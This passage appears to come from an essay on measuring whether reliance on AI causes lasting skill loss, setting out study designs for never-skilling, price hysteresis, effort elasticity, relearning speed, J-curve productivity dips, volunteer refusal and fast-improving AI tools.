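Never-skilling needs a different method, because people who never learned a skill have no earlier results to compare against. Researchers could give the same test, without AI, to people who trained before AI, people who trained with it before schools adapted, and people who trained after schools adapted. If the second group did worse than the first but the third did as well as the first, the decline would have been temporary and there would be no lock-in. If each new group did worse than the last, even though schools were trying to teach the skill, lock-in would look much more likely.

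Cohorts also differ in other ways, such as their schooling during the pandemic. The fairest comparison would be between people who graduated in the same year from programmes that adopted AI at different times.

It is too early to collect much of this evidence. The first students to have ChatGPT for the whole of a four-year degree will graduate in 2027, and the first specialist doctors to have it throughout their training will finish much later.

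### Following use as prices rise and fall

If people are locked in, a price rise should reduce AI use less than the earlier price cut increased it. Wu and colleagues compared two prices in a small experiment, but they didn't change anyone's price during the session. Participants earned a point for each correct answer, and each request for help cost some of them 0.1 points and others 0.18. They made an average of 6.67 requests at the lower price and 3.33 at the higher one, although the difference could be due to chance. To test whether past prices have a lasting effect, researchers could start one group on cheap help and another on expensive help, then charge both the same price and see whether they still behaved differently months later.

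Data from real markets would be harder to interpret, because people who simply react late also produce a gap between the level of benefit at which they take up AI and the level at which they give it up. A gap caused by delay shrinks as the benefit changes more slowly, whereas hysteresis leaves a gap however slow the change is. In Lambiotte's simulations, the gap was 0.41 when the benefit changed very slowly and 0.92 when it changed about thirty times as fast. But if people reconsider their use of AI once a week, the slow rise in those simulations would take about 70 years and the fast one about two.

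Researchers could compare groups that face the same price for AI today but had different access to it in the past. A company could randomly assign customers to one, three, six or twelve months of free access, then charge everyone the normal price. Lambiotte's model predicts that the free period will have little lasting effect if it is shorter than some critical duration and a large one if it is longer. If AI use a year later rose smoothly with the length of the free period, that would fit ordinary habit better than Lambiotte's model.

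### How to measure effort elasticity and relearning speed

The knowledge-collapse model has a trap only if the effort elasticity is above 4. Kallel and El Louadi propose using staggered AI rollouts to estimate how people respond to AI, as measured by public contributions such as documentation and shared code. They want researchers to count people who contribute less separately from people who stop altogether, because they expect those who stop to matter more for collapse.

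As they acknowledge, this would not measure the model's elasticity, which is how strongly effort responds to its reward, because a rollout shows how far contributions fall when AI arrives but not how much AI reduced the reward. Researchers could instead change the reward directly, by randomly offering people different bonuses for a later test without AI and recording how long they practise. If doubling the reward raised practice from two hours a week to three, the elasticity would be ln(1.5)/ln(2), or about 0.6. With an elasticity of 4, practice would rise sixteenfold, to 32 hours a week.

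This method's estimate could be too low. People also practise out of pride or for their careers, so doubling the bonus less than doubles their total reward. And they may respond more over ten years than over ten weeks, as workplaces come to expect less unaided skill.

Relearning speed is easier to estimate. Researchers need an unaided score from before people relied on AI, another from when they stop using it, and several more afterwards. In the clinic, the shortfall was six points at first. If it shrank to one point in six months, it would have halved about every 2.3 months, and if it shrank only to five, about every 23 months. Researchers should also record how long people keep working without AI when they are free to go back to it, because in Lambiotte's model a return depends on relearning speed relative to perseverance.

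### Is the loss just the dip in a J-curve?

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models a temporary dip in measured productivity. A major new technology pays off only after firms have retrained people and reorganised their work. Suppose a firm with 100 workers has ten of them spend a year on this. It sells a tenth less, so its measured productivity falls, although the ten workers have been building something valuable that the accounts leave out. When the new arrangement starts to work, sales rise, and productivity looks better than it is because the accounts omitted the earlier investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, like a letter J.

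In this version the dip is partly an illusion, but McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) also found real losses in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. They used Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, so most of the AI they studied predates ChatGPT. At first, productivity was 1.33 per cent lower for each standard deviation increase in a plant's AI use. For plants whose decision to adopt depended on having AI expertise, the estimated loss was about 44 per cent, which the researchers don't consider typical. They also found that unfinished goods piled up and firms cut jobs. Over the following years, early adopters that survived grew faster on average.

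The last result makes temporary adjustment more plausible, but it doesn't include firms that failed. The data also don't show when the gains overtook the losses. About half of the productivity loss at older plants came from abandoning management practices that had worked well. If those plants never restored the practices, that part of the loss would be permanent, even if AI eventually more than made up for it.

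Output can follow a J-curve even if the loss of skill is lasting. The clinic's doctors find more growths than ever while they have AI, so the clinic's output could rise for decades while unaided detection stayed at 25 per cent. The loss of skill would be temporary only if unaided detection at least returned to its starting level.

### Who refuses to take part?

People who depend most on AI may not volunteer to give it up. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, had this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. It recruited 57 developers and randomly chose which of their tasks they could do with AI. More and more developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. That rate, down from $150 in an earlier study, also put people off. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held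 back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the group without AI.

A study of skill loss would have the same problem. Suppose 30 of 100 programmers have lost half their skill and the other 70 have lost none. If the 30 refuse to be tested, researchers will find no loss, even though the average loss is 15 per cent. A skilled programmer may also refuse because they dislike working slowly, so refusing doesn't prove lost skill. Employers and licensing bodies could reduce the problem by testing everyone.

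### Has the knowledge disappeared or moved?

Public records also leave out knowledge that people now share in private. Kallel and El Louadi suggest asking companies for data from private channels, or tracking several public sites at once to see whether people have moved between them. But the reasoning in a private chat may be the programmer's own or only the AI's. Regularly testing a random sample of programmers without AI would show more directly whether the profession knows less.

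### Can researchers keep up with AI?

The AI also changes during any study long enough to be useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. At that rate, it grows about a hundredfold in two years. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and reports that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Even if the doubling time were 10 per cent longer, time horizons would grow about 67-fold in two years.

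A programmer who joins a two-year study will be using a very different tool by the end. If their skill declines faster in the second year, the cause may be a self-reinforcing loss of skill or just a better AI. Researchers could hold the AI constant by keeping everyone on the old version, but few people would accept that, and the results would soon apply only to a tool nobody else used. Specialised systems may be easier to study. The Norwegian trial used the second version of one colonoscopy system and took more than three years.

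Rapid change is an even bigger problem for tests of hysteresis, which require conditions to return to what they were. A company can restore last year's prices, but its AI will have improved in the meantime, so people who keep using it may be sensibly choosing a better product. Comparing groups with different histories at the same moment avoids much of this problem, because both groups choose from the same AI systems.

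### What would count against each side?

The case for lock-in through lost skill would be much weaker if people in several professions relied on AI for years, lost access to it, and regained most of their skill within months. It would be weaker still if they kept practising once they could use AI again, or if groups that had adopted AI at different times ended up with similar skills.

Low skill after several years would not rule out temporary adjustment, because people may have had no reason to relearn. The clinic's doctors might stay at 25 per cent because nobody minded. The temporary-adjustment explanation would be hard to defend if they stayed there despite good teaching, time to practise and a real reward for improving. It would also be hard to defend if two similar professions had the same AI at the same price, but one remained far less skilled for many years just because it had adopted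 AI earlier.

No one has yet directly tested the second of the four premises, that the loss feeds on itself. Experiments have tested whether AI reduces practice. There is small-scale evidence that better conditions are attainable, since the Turkish pupils who used a tutor that gave hints learned more than those who used an ordinary chatbot. The evidence that individuals can't leave on their own is indirect. METR found that many developers don't want to give up AI, which doesn't show that they are unable to.

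To test the second premise, researchers could randomly assign some AI users to practise without it for several months. They would then let everyone use as much AI as they liked, and track both their use and their skill. If the people who hadn't practised chose to use more AI and lost more skill as a result, this would show that losing skill leads people to use more AI, which causes further loss.

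The size of the effect would also matter. Suppose a loss of 10 points of skill leads people to rely on AI more, and the extra reliance lowers their skill by another 4 points. If each further loss is also 40 per cent as large as the one before, the total loss levels off at about 17 points. If the extra reliance lowers their skill by 12 points instead, and each further loss is also larger than the one before, skill keeps falling until something else stops it.
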